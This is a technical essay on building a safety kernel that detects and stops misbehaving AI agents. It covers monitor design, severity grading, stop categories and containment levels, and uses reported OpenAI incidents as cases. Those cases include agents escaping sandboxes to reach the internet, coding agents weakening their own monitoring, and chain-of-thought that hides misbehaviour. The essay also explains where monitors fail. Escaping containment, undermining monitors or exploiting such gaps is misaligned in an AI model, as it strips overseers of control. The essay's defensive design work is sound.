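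Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both use probes to catch people who try to extract dangerous information from a model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. A probe trained for that purpose may not recognise a model that breaks rules on its own initiative, which is what a kernel for agents mostly needs to detect. Even for misuse, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that no defence is perfectly robust.

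A probe gives a score but no explanation. An engineer who sees a score of 0.93 cannot tell from it what the agent was doing, so probes are best used to flag activity for closer review.

### A second model as reviewer

Another language model often examines the anomaly more closely by reading the agent's commands and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning written before it acts. Unlike a probe, this reviewer can explain its judgment in words that a person can check, though the explanation may be wrong.

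The reviewer depends on how much the agent's reasoning reveals. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. A study listed in OpenAI's *Research and releases* examines how training and architecture affect whether a chain of thought is useful for oversight. Both differ between models, so a detector that relies on visible reasoning has to be tested again for each new one.

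An agent that does not reveal its reasoning must still issue a command to copy a file. Rules and reviewers that check actions should therefore be less affected by missing reasoning than those that check the reasoning itself, though an action's purpose is harder to judge without it. A reviewer's judgment alone is enough to pause a single action or call in a person. Stopping a whole job should also require another kind of evidence, unless the possible harm is so large that a wrong stop hardly matters.

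### Harm, reversibility and speed

The other half of the grade is how bad the event would be. *MI9* gives an example scoring system that rates five factors from 1 to 3: the importance of the work to the business, the money at risk, the legal rules involved, the difficulty of recovery and the time pressure. A possible loss below $10,000 scores 1 and one above $100,000 scores 3. An action that people can easily reverse scores 1 and a permanent one scores 3.

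The scores are only an example, and MI9 leaves each organisation to decide how to combine them. Averaging them would be a mistake because it can understate a serious risk. Suppose an agent in a test environment publishes a secret key. The incident scores 1 on three factors, because the work is unimportant, no money is directly at risk and no law applies. It scores 3 on the other two, because publication is immediate and can't be undone. The average is 1.8, or medium risk, although the key might open every system the company has.

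An anomaly is critical if the harm would be serious, people could not undo it, and it would happen before a person could step in. These three conditions matter most for a kernel, and requiring all three is better than averaging them, because if any is missing there is usually a better response than an automatic stop. When an agent deletes files that have good backups, someone can restore them. When it slowly fills a disk over two days, someone can be told in the morning.

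Speed here means the time until the harm is done, compared with the time a person needs to respond. The same anomaly may therefore be critical at night but only serious during office hours, when an engineer is at a desk. Few companies will want severity grades that depend on the time of day, so it's safer to assume the slowest response they would realistically get.

An attack on the kernel should count as critical whatever its scores. Changing one of the kernel's settings does no direct harm, and an engineer could reverse it in a minute, but the change may remove the only means of stopping whatever comes next. The table applies these considerations to the storage and invoice agents, with illustrative grades.

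| What the detector reports | Harm if true | Can people undo it? | Time until harm | Grade and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to write to the kernel's settings | Loss of the means to stop it | Perhaps not, because later actions may go unchecked | Immediate | Critical on one report |
| The agent copies the customer table to an unlisted address | Theft of personal data | No | Seconds | Critical on one report |
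| The agent starts another job with monitoring switched off | Unobserved work of any kind | Unknown | Minutes | Critical on one report |
| The agent tries to pay over $10,000 to an unlisted account | Loss of money | Rarely, once the bank has paid | Seconds | Block the payment; critical if the agent tries again by another route |
| The agent deletes thousands of files that have backups | Lost working time | Yes | Seconds | Serious; hold further deletions and page a person |
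| A reviewing model suspects the agent of evading a restriction | Depends on the restriction | Unknown | Unknown | Critical if another kind of detector agrees; otherwise page a person |
| The mix of commands drifts from normal | Unknown | Unknown | Hours or days | Minor; monitor more closely |

The payment rule shows why the kernel grades an anomaly separately from choosing a response. It can refuse the payment at once because a refusal disrupts little and affects only that payment. It need not stop the whole job, because the cause might be a typing error in an invoice, though a second attempt through another account would make that less likely.

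The grade also has to take the agent's powers into account. MI9 rates each agent for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers between sessions), and responds more forcefully to the same violation when the agent's rating is higher. Its strongest graded response is isolation. In its example for an investment bank, MI9 isolates the most powerful trading agents when a position exceeds 150% of its limit, and an agent that answers customers when there is unauthorised access to an account.

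### Why rare events produce false stops

A detector that makes very few mistakes can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Critical events are so rare among harmless actions that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Suppose a company's agents take N = 10 million actions a day, of which C = 10 are critical. A detector catches a critical action with probability d = 99% and raises a false alarm on a harmless one with probability f = 1 in 10,000. If the kernel stops a job at every alarm, the numbers for one day are

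false stops = f × (N − C) = 0.0001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 1,000

correct stops = d × C = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

share of stops that are correct = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 stops are spurious. Better detection hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all ten critical actions would cause 1,000 spurious stops. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters more, but it would have to fall to about one in a million before half the stops were correct.

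A 1% share might still be acceptable. If a needless stop costs L and an unstopped critical event costs H, then a stop with probability p of being correct is worth making when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

When p is 1%, stopping is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than 99 times the harm of a needless stop. Losing the customer database is surely worse than losing 99 nights of file clearing, so the arithmetic alone may favour stopping. But after a few weeks of 1,000 false stops a day, somebody will probably set an inhibit, which would also block the 9.9 correct stops.

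Actual critical events may be even rarer than in this example. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest. The alert count alone cannot show whether almost nothing critical happened or the monitor missed critical events. If almost nothing critical happened, nearly every automatic stop in that period would have been a mistake, however good the detector.

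The base rate also affects how to read published test results. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations, with a false positive rate of 0.0121%. They define that rate as false alarms divided by all detections, whereas f in the example is false alarms divided by all harmless actions. Their figure therefore depends on how common attacks are, and about two-thirds of the scenarios (671) were attacks. In a company where one action in a million is critical, the same detector would have a far higher rate by their definition. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs and calculated the scores, so the test conditions were very different from those in a working bank.

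MI9 detected nearly all attempted violations but blocked only about 58% of them before they were complete. The blocking rate matters more for a kernel, because even a correct alarm doesn't protect records that have already leaked.

#### Two detectors out of three

A well-known remedy is to use three detectors and stop only when at least two agree. Plant engineers often arrange sensors this way. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the chance that two particular ones both raise a false alarm on the same harmless action is f². There are three possible pairs, and a small correction avoids counting the case in which all three are wrong more than once:

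false stops = N × (3f² − 2f³) ≈ 10,000,000 × 3 × 0.0001² = 0.3 a day

The same formula with d in place of f gives the share of critical actions caught:

3d² − 2d³ = 3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.9703 ≈ 99.97%

Requiring two of three detectors to agree before a stop would cut false stops from 1,000 a day to about two a week. It would also cut missed critical actions from about one every ten days with a single detector to roughly one every eleven months, because at least two detectors would have to miss the same action. About 97% of stops would be correct.

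These results depend almost entirely on the word "independently". Suppose that 5% of false alarms have a cause that affects all three detectors, such as an unusual but legitimate database migration that looks like theft from every angle. Two out of three always agree about those, so voting does nothing to remove them. With s as the shared fraction,

false stops ≈ N × (s × f + 3 × ((1 − s) × f)²) ≈ 50 + 0.3 a day

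There are again about 50 false stops a day, and only about one stop in six is correct. A shared fraction of 5% is not pessimistic, because two language models that read the same transcript might well share far more.

Shared errors matter so much because voting leaves so few false stops from independent ones. Independent errors cause 0.3 false stops a day, and shared errors cause as many when s reaches 3f, or 0.03%. Voting therefore gives its full benefit only if fewer than about one false alarm in 3,300 has a common cause, and no set of detectors for AI agents is likely to achieve that. Shared misses matter much less. If 5% of misses were shared too, the three detectors would still catch about 99.92% of critical actions.

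When three detectors vote on whether an anomaly is critical, they should use different evidence, even if each is somewhat less accurate. A network log, a probe on the model's activations and a reviewer that reads the commands are less likely to make the same mistake than three reviewers are. Voting works only if all three detectors can judge the same event, and a rule about network addresses is no help when an agent is deleting files. Voting should also not apply to the firmest rules, such as one against writing to the kernel's own settings, because waiting for a second detector to agree would make the response less certain and gain nothing.

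### OpenAI's staged monitoring

Voting requires every detector to examine every action, which takes a lot of compute if one of them is a large language model. Detectors can instead run in stages, so that those needing little compute examine every action and those needing more examine only the actions already flagged. In the example, the first detector flags about 1,010 of the day's 10 million actions. If an investigator examines those, catching 99% of the critical ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the rest, about 9.8 correct stops and 10 false ones remain, so about half the stops are correct. Detection falls to about 98%, because a critical action must be caught at both stages.

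OpenAI adopted a staged design in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Until then it had mainly monitored internal use of its strongest models and their main training runs, and did not monitor every run that used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, in which activation classifiers run at every fragment of a model's output. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power and examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

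OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If a violation of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but people still make the decision, and the two periods together could last an hour. The storage agent would issue about 900 commands in that time, so the process suits slow investigations better than the events a safety kernel exists to stop.

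The requirement covers all trial-and-error training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability, it covers all use with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20% of the inference it covers, and OpenAI treats this as an internal research cost that it will not pass on to customers. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall cost is unknown.

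By 29 October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that OpenAI tunes the probes in the first layer to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. This makes sense in a staged design, because a later layer can dismiss a false alarm but can't examine an event that never reaches it. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. The sample would catch only about one in twenty missed events, but it lets OpenAI estimate how many the probes miss.

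The next layer is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents go straight to this reviewer, without the probes. It checks them at the end of each turn (one stretch of work by the agent) and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. Because turns can be long, OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. Another agent investigates what the reviewer flags, and can read the flagged agent's history and run code to test its explanation.

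When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with these monitors switched on, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The original incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misbehaviour monitors were not running. Thirty hours is a large margin, but replaying a known incident is a fairly easy test, and OpenAI is still studying whether its probes detect kinds of misbehaviour they were not trained on.

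### Alerts with too low a grade

A detector can flag an event but assign it the wrong severity. After a September 2026 run in which an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI searched its records and found earlier cases of the same kind. The monitoring system had not given all of them the severity OpenAI expected. Mediafax reports that in some cases the system treated the attempt at outside access as a failure because the agent did not get the information it was seeking, although it had sent requests to outside services.

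DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* describes a clear example of this mistake. Some outside services replied with a fixed message that they had closed down, and the monitor treated the message as evidence that the agent had no internet access. Any reply from an outside service is evidence that the agent did have access.

The monitor had used the agent's success at its task to judge whether it had crossed the boundary, but only the crossing matters for the grade. If the storage agent sent customer records to an unlisted address and got an error message in return, the records might still have arrived. Even an attempt that fails entirely shows that the agent is willing to try, and the next attempt may work. A fixed rule such as "no request may leave this environment" would have avoided the confusion, because whether a request breaks the rule doesn't depend on what the agent learned from the reply.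 OpenAI's network recorded the requests, but the sensor for unusual traffic of this type did not cover that environment.

In the September run, the monitor assigned the correct grade and raised a highest-priority alert within about 15 minutes. In the system OpenAI described in October, the last layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person, at least for sensitive work. This is a good way to address the earlier errors because the logs don't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the agent achieved.

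The rules for what counts as critical can also have gaps. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. In both, coding agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Neither case received the highest grade, possibly because neither agent was attacking anything. But a kernel has to react to the loss of its own detectors without waiting for the agent's motives to be established.

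## What the kernel does when it fires

A kernel acts at once on a critical anomaly, so its designers must decide beforehand what it will do. A weak action may stop the model but leave running the programs it has started, while a drastic one may leave a task half finished, which is sometimes worse than letting it continue.

### What each action stops

A kernel has seven main actions available, and it can combine them.

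| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse model output | Every new command from the model | Programs the agent has already started |
| Block tool calls | Calls that pass through the kernel's checkpoint | The model, which can try another route, and programs already started |
| Revoke credentials | New logins by the agent and its programs | Sessions that are still valid, and work that needs no login |
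| Cut the network | Traffic in and out of the machine | Programs on the machine, and jobs the agent has started elsewhere |
| Freeze the job | Everything in the job, with its memory preserved | Jobs elsewhere, and requests that outside services have already accepted |
| Kill the job | Everything in the job, and its memory is lost | The same as for freezing |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The model's control of the task | The task itself, usually in a reduced form |

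Refusing output, as Control Room does, is enough to stop an experiment that needs the model at every step. But the storage agent's copying program, once started, runs without the model, so the kernel must also freeze the machine it runs on or cut that machine's network connection.

Blocking a single tool call is the least disruptive response, but a persistent agent may look for another way to do the same thing. According to OpenAI, its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but a long-running model it used internally in 2026 often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. A kernel that blocks calls should therefore count its refusals and take stronger action after a few.

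Revoking credentials affects the agent's programs wherever they run, including on machines nobody has noticed. However, the kernel can revoke only the credentials it knows about, and some services keep accepting sessions that began before the revocation.

Cutting the network is a quick way to stop data theft. It doesn't stop a program from deleting files on the same machine, and it may block reports from logs and detectors that use the same network. Those need a separate channel that the agent's programs can't use.

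Freezing or killing a job stops everything in it. A frozen job keeps its memory, including the agent's recent commands and any half-written files, so investigators can examine it and operators can resume it if the shutdown was a false alarm. Killing the job destroys that evidence unless the kernel copies it first. However, a frozen job can resume by mistake.

For the storage agent, a sensible order would be to cut the network, freeze the machine, revoke the credentials, copy the memory to a disk the agent cannot reach, and only then kill the job. Cutting the network comes first because the customer records could be gone within seconds.

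### Stop categories in machine safety

Engineers who design factory machines face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines the options as three stop categories, and ISO 13850 sets out how emergency stops should work. Eaton's *Emergency stop and emergency switching off, Not-Aus vs. Not-Halt* explains both.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. Engineers call it uncontrolled because the machine then coasts to a standstill or is slowed by a mechanical brake. The closest counterpart for an AI agent is to kill its job, cut its network and block its credentials together, whatever it is doing. If the kernel only refuses model output, the agent's programs can keep running for a while, as a heavy saw blade keeps turning after its motor loses power.

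In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power while they slow the machine down. wenglor's *Stop Category* describes a delayed disconnection after the machine has reached a safe state. To stop an agent this way, the kernel would refuse new work, let the current step finish, and then withdraw access and end the job. This works only if whatever finishes the step is reliable, so ordinary software should do it rather than the model under suspicion. The kernel should also cut off access after a fixed time, even if the step is incomplete.

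A category 2 stop also slows the machine in a controlled way, but the power stays on and the motors hold their position. The AI counterpart is a pause that leaves the agent's memory, credentials and connections in place so it can resume immediately. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions does roughly this when it pauses a session for the user to inspect.

Both Eaton and wenglor warn against using category 2 in a dangerous situation, and wenglor reserves it for changes of operating mode. A motor that still has power can move if its controller fails. Similarly, a paused agent with live credentials can act if a scheduler resumes it by mistake. At critical severity, the kernel should therefore always withdraw access when it pauses an agent. An agent is easier to handle than a motor in this respect, because the kernel can remove all its ability to act and still keep its memory.

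Schneider Electric states that a machine's risk assessment and functional requirements determine which stop categories it needs. For an agent, somebody has to make that assessment before the job starts, and the safety case would be a natural place to record it. The categories carry over to AI, but ISO 13850 assumes that a person always triggers an emergency stop by hand, whereas a safety kernel triggers it automatically.

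### The safe-state problem

A saw is harmless once it stops, but whether it is safe to stop an AI agent often depends on the timing. For example, an agent might move customer addresses between database tables by deleting each group from the old table before writing it to the new one. Stopping the agent between those two steps loses that group of addresses, while stopping it a second earlier or later would do no damage.

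Wang and colleagues give two examples from banking. If a kernel stops a trading agent halfway through its work, the bank may have bought one investment but not the second one meant to offset its risk. Blocking an agent that monitors risk, which is itself a safeguard, could disrupt supervision of an entire trading desk.

The problem is easier to see with robots, because a robot may be holding something when it stops. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot may have dropped an object or hit someone, whereas a blocked message in software leaves nothing physical behind. The paper describes a control layer outside the agent that checks each action beforehand, monitors it as it happens, and can interrupt it, roll it back or call in a person. In 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during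 a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of its recoveries succeeded.

Even in these simulations, about one recovery in eleven failed. The 22.2% is partly due to missed detections, since the layer detected only about 61% of violations while actions were under way. Filters that checked actions only in advance detected none of these, although they were just as good at blocking forbidden actions before they began. The contrast with software is also less sharp than it seems, because stopping a batch of payments partway leaves some of them already made, even though blocking a single payment leaves nothing behind.

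A safe state can also become unsafe over time. A program frozen in the middle of a database change may hold locks on the records it was changing, and other programs that need those records then have to wait. A ten-second pause may go unnoticed, but after ten minutes the company's website may be down.

Designers can do a lot before the kernel fires to keep a shutdown from leaving work half-finished. Databases let programmers group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Agents could do much more of their work in small steps like this, each leaving things consistent. A kernel could then make a category 1 stop at the end of the current step, as long as the step would finish before the harm occurs. If steps last at most two seconds and the harm would take thirty, the kernel can wait. If the agent is sending out customer records, each second of delay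 exposes more of them, so the kernel should cut it off immediately.

### Handing over to a backup controller

When a system has no safe resting state, another controller has to take over. The Sant'Anna pendulum, which has a neural network and a simpler backup, is an example of the Simplex architecture.

The computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) set out the reasoning in a paper on software reliability. Many engineers believed that software becomes more robust if it includes several different versions of the same program, and Sha questioned this. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the argument as a formula:

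R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort put into building it, and k is a constant. Complexity makes failure more likely and effort makes it less likely, but effort is limited.

Suppose that a program with the whole budget fails on average once in ten years. Its chance of getting through one year is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the company splits the same budget among three versions and needs any two of them to work, each version has only a 74% chance, and the group has

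3 × 0.741² − 2 × 0.741³ ≈ 83%

The three versions together are therefore less reliable than the single program. Now suppose that the company spends nine-tenths of the budget on the main program and one-tenth on a backup that is a tenth as complex. The main program has an 89.5% chance of getting through the year and the backup has 90.5%. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (0.105 × 0.095) ≈ 99%

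This assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch between them never fails, so the real gain would be smaller, but it still shows why the backup should be simple. The backup can be simple because it only has to meet the safety requirement. For example, power steering makes a car easier to steer, but safety requires only that the driver can still steer when the power fails, which a mechanical link allows.

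#### When to switch

A backup is useless if it takes over too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at the moment. The safe set is a smaller set inside it, from which the system can go on obeying the rules for ever. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, since it hasn't hit the wall, but it is not in the safe set. Formally, S is a safe set if

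x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

where x(t) is the state of the system at time t. In words, a system that starts in S under the given controller stays in S.

If the car can brake at a = 8 metres per second squared, then its distance d from the wall and its speed v must satisfy

d > v² / 2a

At 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second), this comes to about 125 metres. A monitor that checks ten times a second must also allow for the 4.5 metres the car covers between checks, so the brakes must come on at about 130 metres, or earlier if the car might be accelerating. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method. Engineers take the region from which the backup can still recover and shrink it by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of each time step. The system switches to the backup as soon as it leaves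 the smaller region.

Runtime assurance extends Simplex. The main controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else, and the assurance mechanism either replaces its commands or changes them as little as safety allows. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times and the cockpit sounded warnings, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

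#### Why an aircraft has a backup and most agents do not

An aircraft suits this approach very well. Instruments measure its height, speed and direction, and well-tested equations predict where it will be in five seconds. The same recovery works whatever the pilot was trying to do, and it ends in level flight, which gives someone time to take over. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that the safety mechanism gets no harder to verify when the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again when the main controller changes. This would be a great advantage with AI models, which companies replace every few months.

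A general-purpose agent seldom meets these conditions. No short list of numbers describes whether a correspondence with a customer is still recoverable, and no equation predicts what will follow from sending a particular file. The backup is a bigger obstacle. A program that could finish whatever the agent was doing, such as repairing a database or negotiating with a supplier, would have to be nearly as capable as the agent. That would make it about as hard to verify, and an unverified backup cannot be relied on to be safe. A smaller language model might be less dangerous, but nobody can prove that its next command will be safe either.

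Agents with a narrow job are easier to back up. If an agent balances a power grid, a conventional control program can take over. For a trading agent, the backup could be a program that only reduces the bank's exposure. If an agent answers letters, the letters can go to a queue for staff, who are slower but don't need to be fast.

Researchers have also relaxed the requirement that engineers verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) instead uses checks while the system is running. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such designs check each proposed sequence of commands before using it, and if the check does not finish in time, they use a stored sequence known to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues proved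 that neural networks in this arrangement prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

A kernel for agents could borrow this idea by requiring a tested way to undo each step before allowing it. This is practical when the step deletes a file or changes a database, but not when it publishes a secret. Recognising when to undo a step would also remain a problem, because an agent has no measurement comparable to the distance to the wall.

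Even in engineering, the switching rule is difficult to get right. Conditions that designers work out in advance take very little computing at run time, but they can be too cautious, so the backup takes over unnecessarily. Some newer designs have several fallbacks instead of one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the approach to perception, the part of an autonomous system that identifies what is around it, and lets the machine-learning component and the safety component cooperate. Perception is harder than keeping a pendulum upright, but there is still a fact about whether an obstacle is there, which is not true of many of the decisions an agent makes.

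### MI9's graded containment

Most agents lack a backup, so the kernel usually has to restrict the agent itself. Wang and colleagues' MI9 offers four levels of containment, intended to preserve as much useful work as possible.

MI9's mildest response is state-preserving monitoring. The agent keeps working with all its tools, but MI9 collects more information and requires a person to approve high-risk decisions. In the investment bank example, a powerful trading agent reaches this level when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations.

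Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task but stops it from making new plans or changing its goals until a person has reviewed it. This is close to a category 1 stop, except that the agent brings itself to a stop. It is a reasonable response when an agent's goals seem to be drifting, but a poor one when the current task is the problem.

The next level is tool restriction, in which MI9 withdraws some of the agent's tools or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access to a database. The trading agent reaches this level if it uses a financial instrument without authorisation. The restriction may also have to apply to any subagents it has started, because otherwise it could pass the forbidden work to them. In another example, a trading agent starts subagents at three times its normal rate during peak trading, so MI9 removes its write access to the trading tools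 and switches it to a simulation.

Execution isolation is the strongest response. MI9 moves the agent to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic replies but have no effect on the outside world, so people can keep gathering evidence about its behaviour without risking outside harm. For an agent that writes research reports for clients, an attempt to communicate with the outside is enough to trigger isolation. But a capable agent may notice that the replies are fake, and its good behaviour after that would prove very little. The company also has to discard the agent's records of work finished in isolation, because that work didn't really happen.

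Wang and colleagues keep termination outside the four levels and reserve it for critical violations that those levels fail to contain, because an abrupt shutdown may corrupt the agent's state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour. Trying milder levels first makes sense for most anomalies, but at critical severity there may be no time to see whether they have worked. The kernel should then go straight to isolation or a freeze, both of which stop outside effects while keeping the agent's state, and leave the decision about termination to a person.

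MI9 also gives the agent clear feedback about its restrictions, so that it doesn't get confused and keep retrying the same action. This is sensible for minor restrictions, but at critical severity the agent should not see stop orders.

### An agent stopped partway through 10,000 payments

Suppose an airline has cancelled several flights and has an agent refund 10,000 passengers an average of $500 each. The agent compiles the list and writes a program that sends two payments a second to the bank. After 6,200 payments, a detector reports that 40 went to the same account, and the kernel trips. The airline has paid out $3.1 million and has $1.9 million left to pay. The bank has not yet replied about the last 20 payments.

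If the kernel only blocks the model's output, the trip doesn't stop the payments. The program already has its list and no longer needs the model, so it sends the other 3,800 payments in about 32 minutes.

Revoking the agent's credential may not help either. In this example, the program uses the credential to get an access token, a pass that is valid for an hour, and the bank checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired. The program renewed its token 20 minutes before the trip. Revocation prevents it from getting another, but the current token works for 40 more minutes, longer than the program needs. If tokens lasted five minutes, the program could send at most 600 more payments after the revocation. If all payments passed through a gateway that the kernel controls, the program could send almost none, because the gateway could refuse them even with a valid token.

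The table compares the stops, assuming that the kernel can reach the payment program.

| Stop | The 3,800 unsent payments | The 20 without a reply | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: kill the program and block its access at once | Never leave | Unknown until someone asks the bank | The airline loses track and pays people twice |
| Category 1: refuse new payments, wait up to 30 seconds for replies, then cut access | Never leave | Usually known before the job ends | The kernel lets the wrong software do the finishing |
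| Category 2: pause the program and leave its access in place | Wait for someone to resume the program | The replies may arrive while the program is paused | The program resumes by mistake, or sends the 20 again |

A category 0 stop is the fastest, but the program kept its list of completed payments in memory, so the stop erases it. If the airline then restarts the batch from the beginning, it pays 6,200 passengers twice and loses another $3.1 million, unless the bank rejects the duplicates. That loss would far exceed the $20,000 that went to the suspicious account.

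The category 1 stop takes up to half a minute longer but makes it much clearer what happened. The gateway should carry it out, because the agent's own program is suspect and might treat all 3,800 remaining payments as work in progress. MI9's planning intervention would fail here because it lets the agent finish its "current task", which is the whole batch.

In a category 2 stop, the program's connection to the bank will probably time out while it is paused. When someone resumes the program the next morning, it may treat the missing replies as failures and send those 20 payments again. Its token will also have expired. Pausing still preserves evidence, because the program's memory may show where the suspicious account number came from. The best response combines the stops. The gateway refuses new payments and collects the outstanding replies, while the kernel freezes the program, revokes its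 access and copies its memory.

#### What the airline needs on record

Whoever finishes or reverses the batch needs a log that the agent could not alter, so the gateway should keep it. Before each payment leaves, the gateway should record a unique identifier, the passenger's booking, the account and the amount, then add the bank's reply and reference number when they arrive. The log then shows whether each payment is unsent, sent without a reply, confirmed or rejected. If the gateway made an entry only after hearing from the bank, the last 20 payments would look unsent, and someone would send them again.

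The payment also has to include the identifier. If the bank refuses any second payment with the same identifier, the airline can safely retry the 20 payments without first finding out what happened to them. The gateway should store a copy of the list that people approved, so investigators can tell whether the 40 account numbers were wrong from the start or changed afterwards.

Reversing payments is much harder than finishing them. Suppose the airline's bank can ask for money back, but the receiving bank may refuse once the account holder has withdrawn it. The airline should then ask for the 40 suspicious payments immediately and, unless the investigation finds more that are wrong, leave the other 6,160 alone. Those passengers are owed their refunds, and recalling the whole batch would take money from thousands of people to recover $20,000. The airline can be this selective only because it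 has a record of each payment, not just a count of 6,200.

Unlike most agent tasks, the remaining 3,800 refunds have a simple backup. The agent may have been needed to work out who is owed what, but an ordinary program can send the payments once staff have checked the list for repeated accounts.

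## Stops that come too late or not at all

A well-chosen stop is useless if it arrives after the harm is done. How much an agent can do before it arrives depends on how fast the agent acts and how long the stop path takes:

exposure = r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Here r is the rate of action, such as tool calls per second. The time to detect runs from the first harmful action to the alert, the time to decide from the alert to the stop order, and the time to act from the order to the moment the system can no longer act. For the storage agent and a ten-minute stop path, the result is 0.25 commands per second × 600 seconds = 150 commands.

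Because the three times add up, shortening any but the longest does little. Exposure is their total multiplied by the agent's call rate, so a kernel can also reduce it by slowing the agent while people look into an alert, even if nobody decides faster. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds makes 180 calls during a 30-minute review. If the kernel allows one call every five minutes until the review ends, the agent makes six.

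Exposure measures the opportunity for harm, not the harm done, since most of those 180 calls might be harmless and a single one might publish a secret key. To keep exposure below one action, the whole stop path has to finish before the agent's next action, which for this agent means within ten seconds. No process that involves a person is that fast. If one action can do irreversible harm, the kernel has to check it before it runs, as it does with payments in the invoice example. Stopping the agent after detecting a problem suits harm that builds up over many actions.

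### The September 2026 run at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, a research agent that OpenAI was training in an environment meant to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot service. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the first such breach OpenAI had disclosed since it announced tighter security on 18 August. The agent doesn't seem to have done much with its access. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, one of which asked for the capital of France, according to *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* in The Straits Times.

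TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's explanation, as quoted by NDTV, is that the missing automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

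Detection worked reasonably well and the reviewer was quick. Nearly all the delay came afterwards. The confusion is understandable, because someone who expects a dangerous run to be stopped automatically and finds it still going may conclude that the system had classified it as safe. In this respect the automatic stop was probably worse than none, because without it the reviewer would have known that the decision was theirs.

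Acknowledging an alert is also a weak response. It tells colleagues that someone has seen the message, and in many paging systems it keeps the alert from going to the next person on call. If the person who acknowledged it then waits for someone else to decide, nobody is trying to get a decision made. An alert of this severity should stay open until someone records either a stop or a reason for not stopping.

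#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that since August the company had expected teams to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A team that is confused about whether to stop a run has not shown that the alert is false, so its confusion should have led to a pause.

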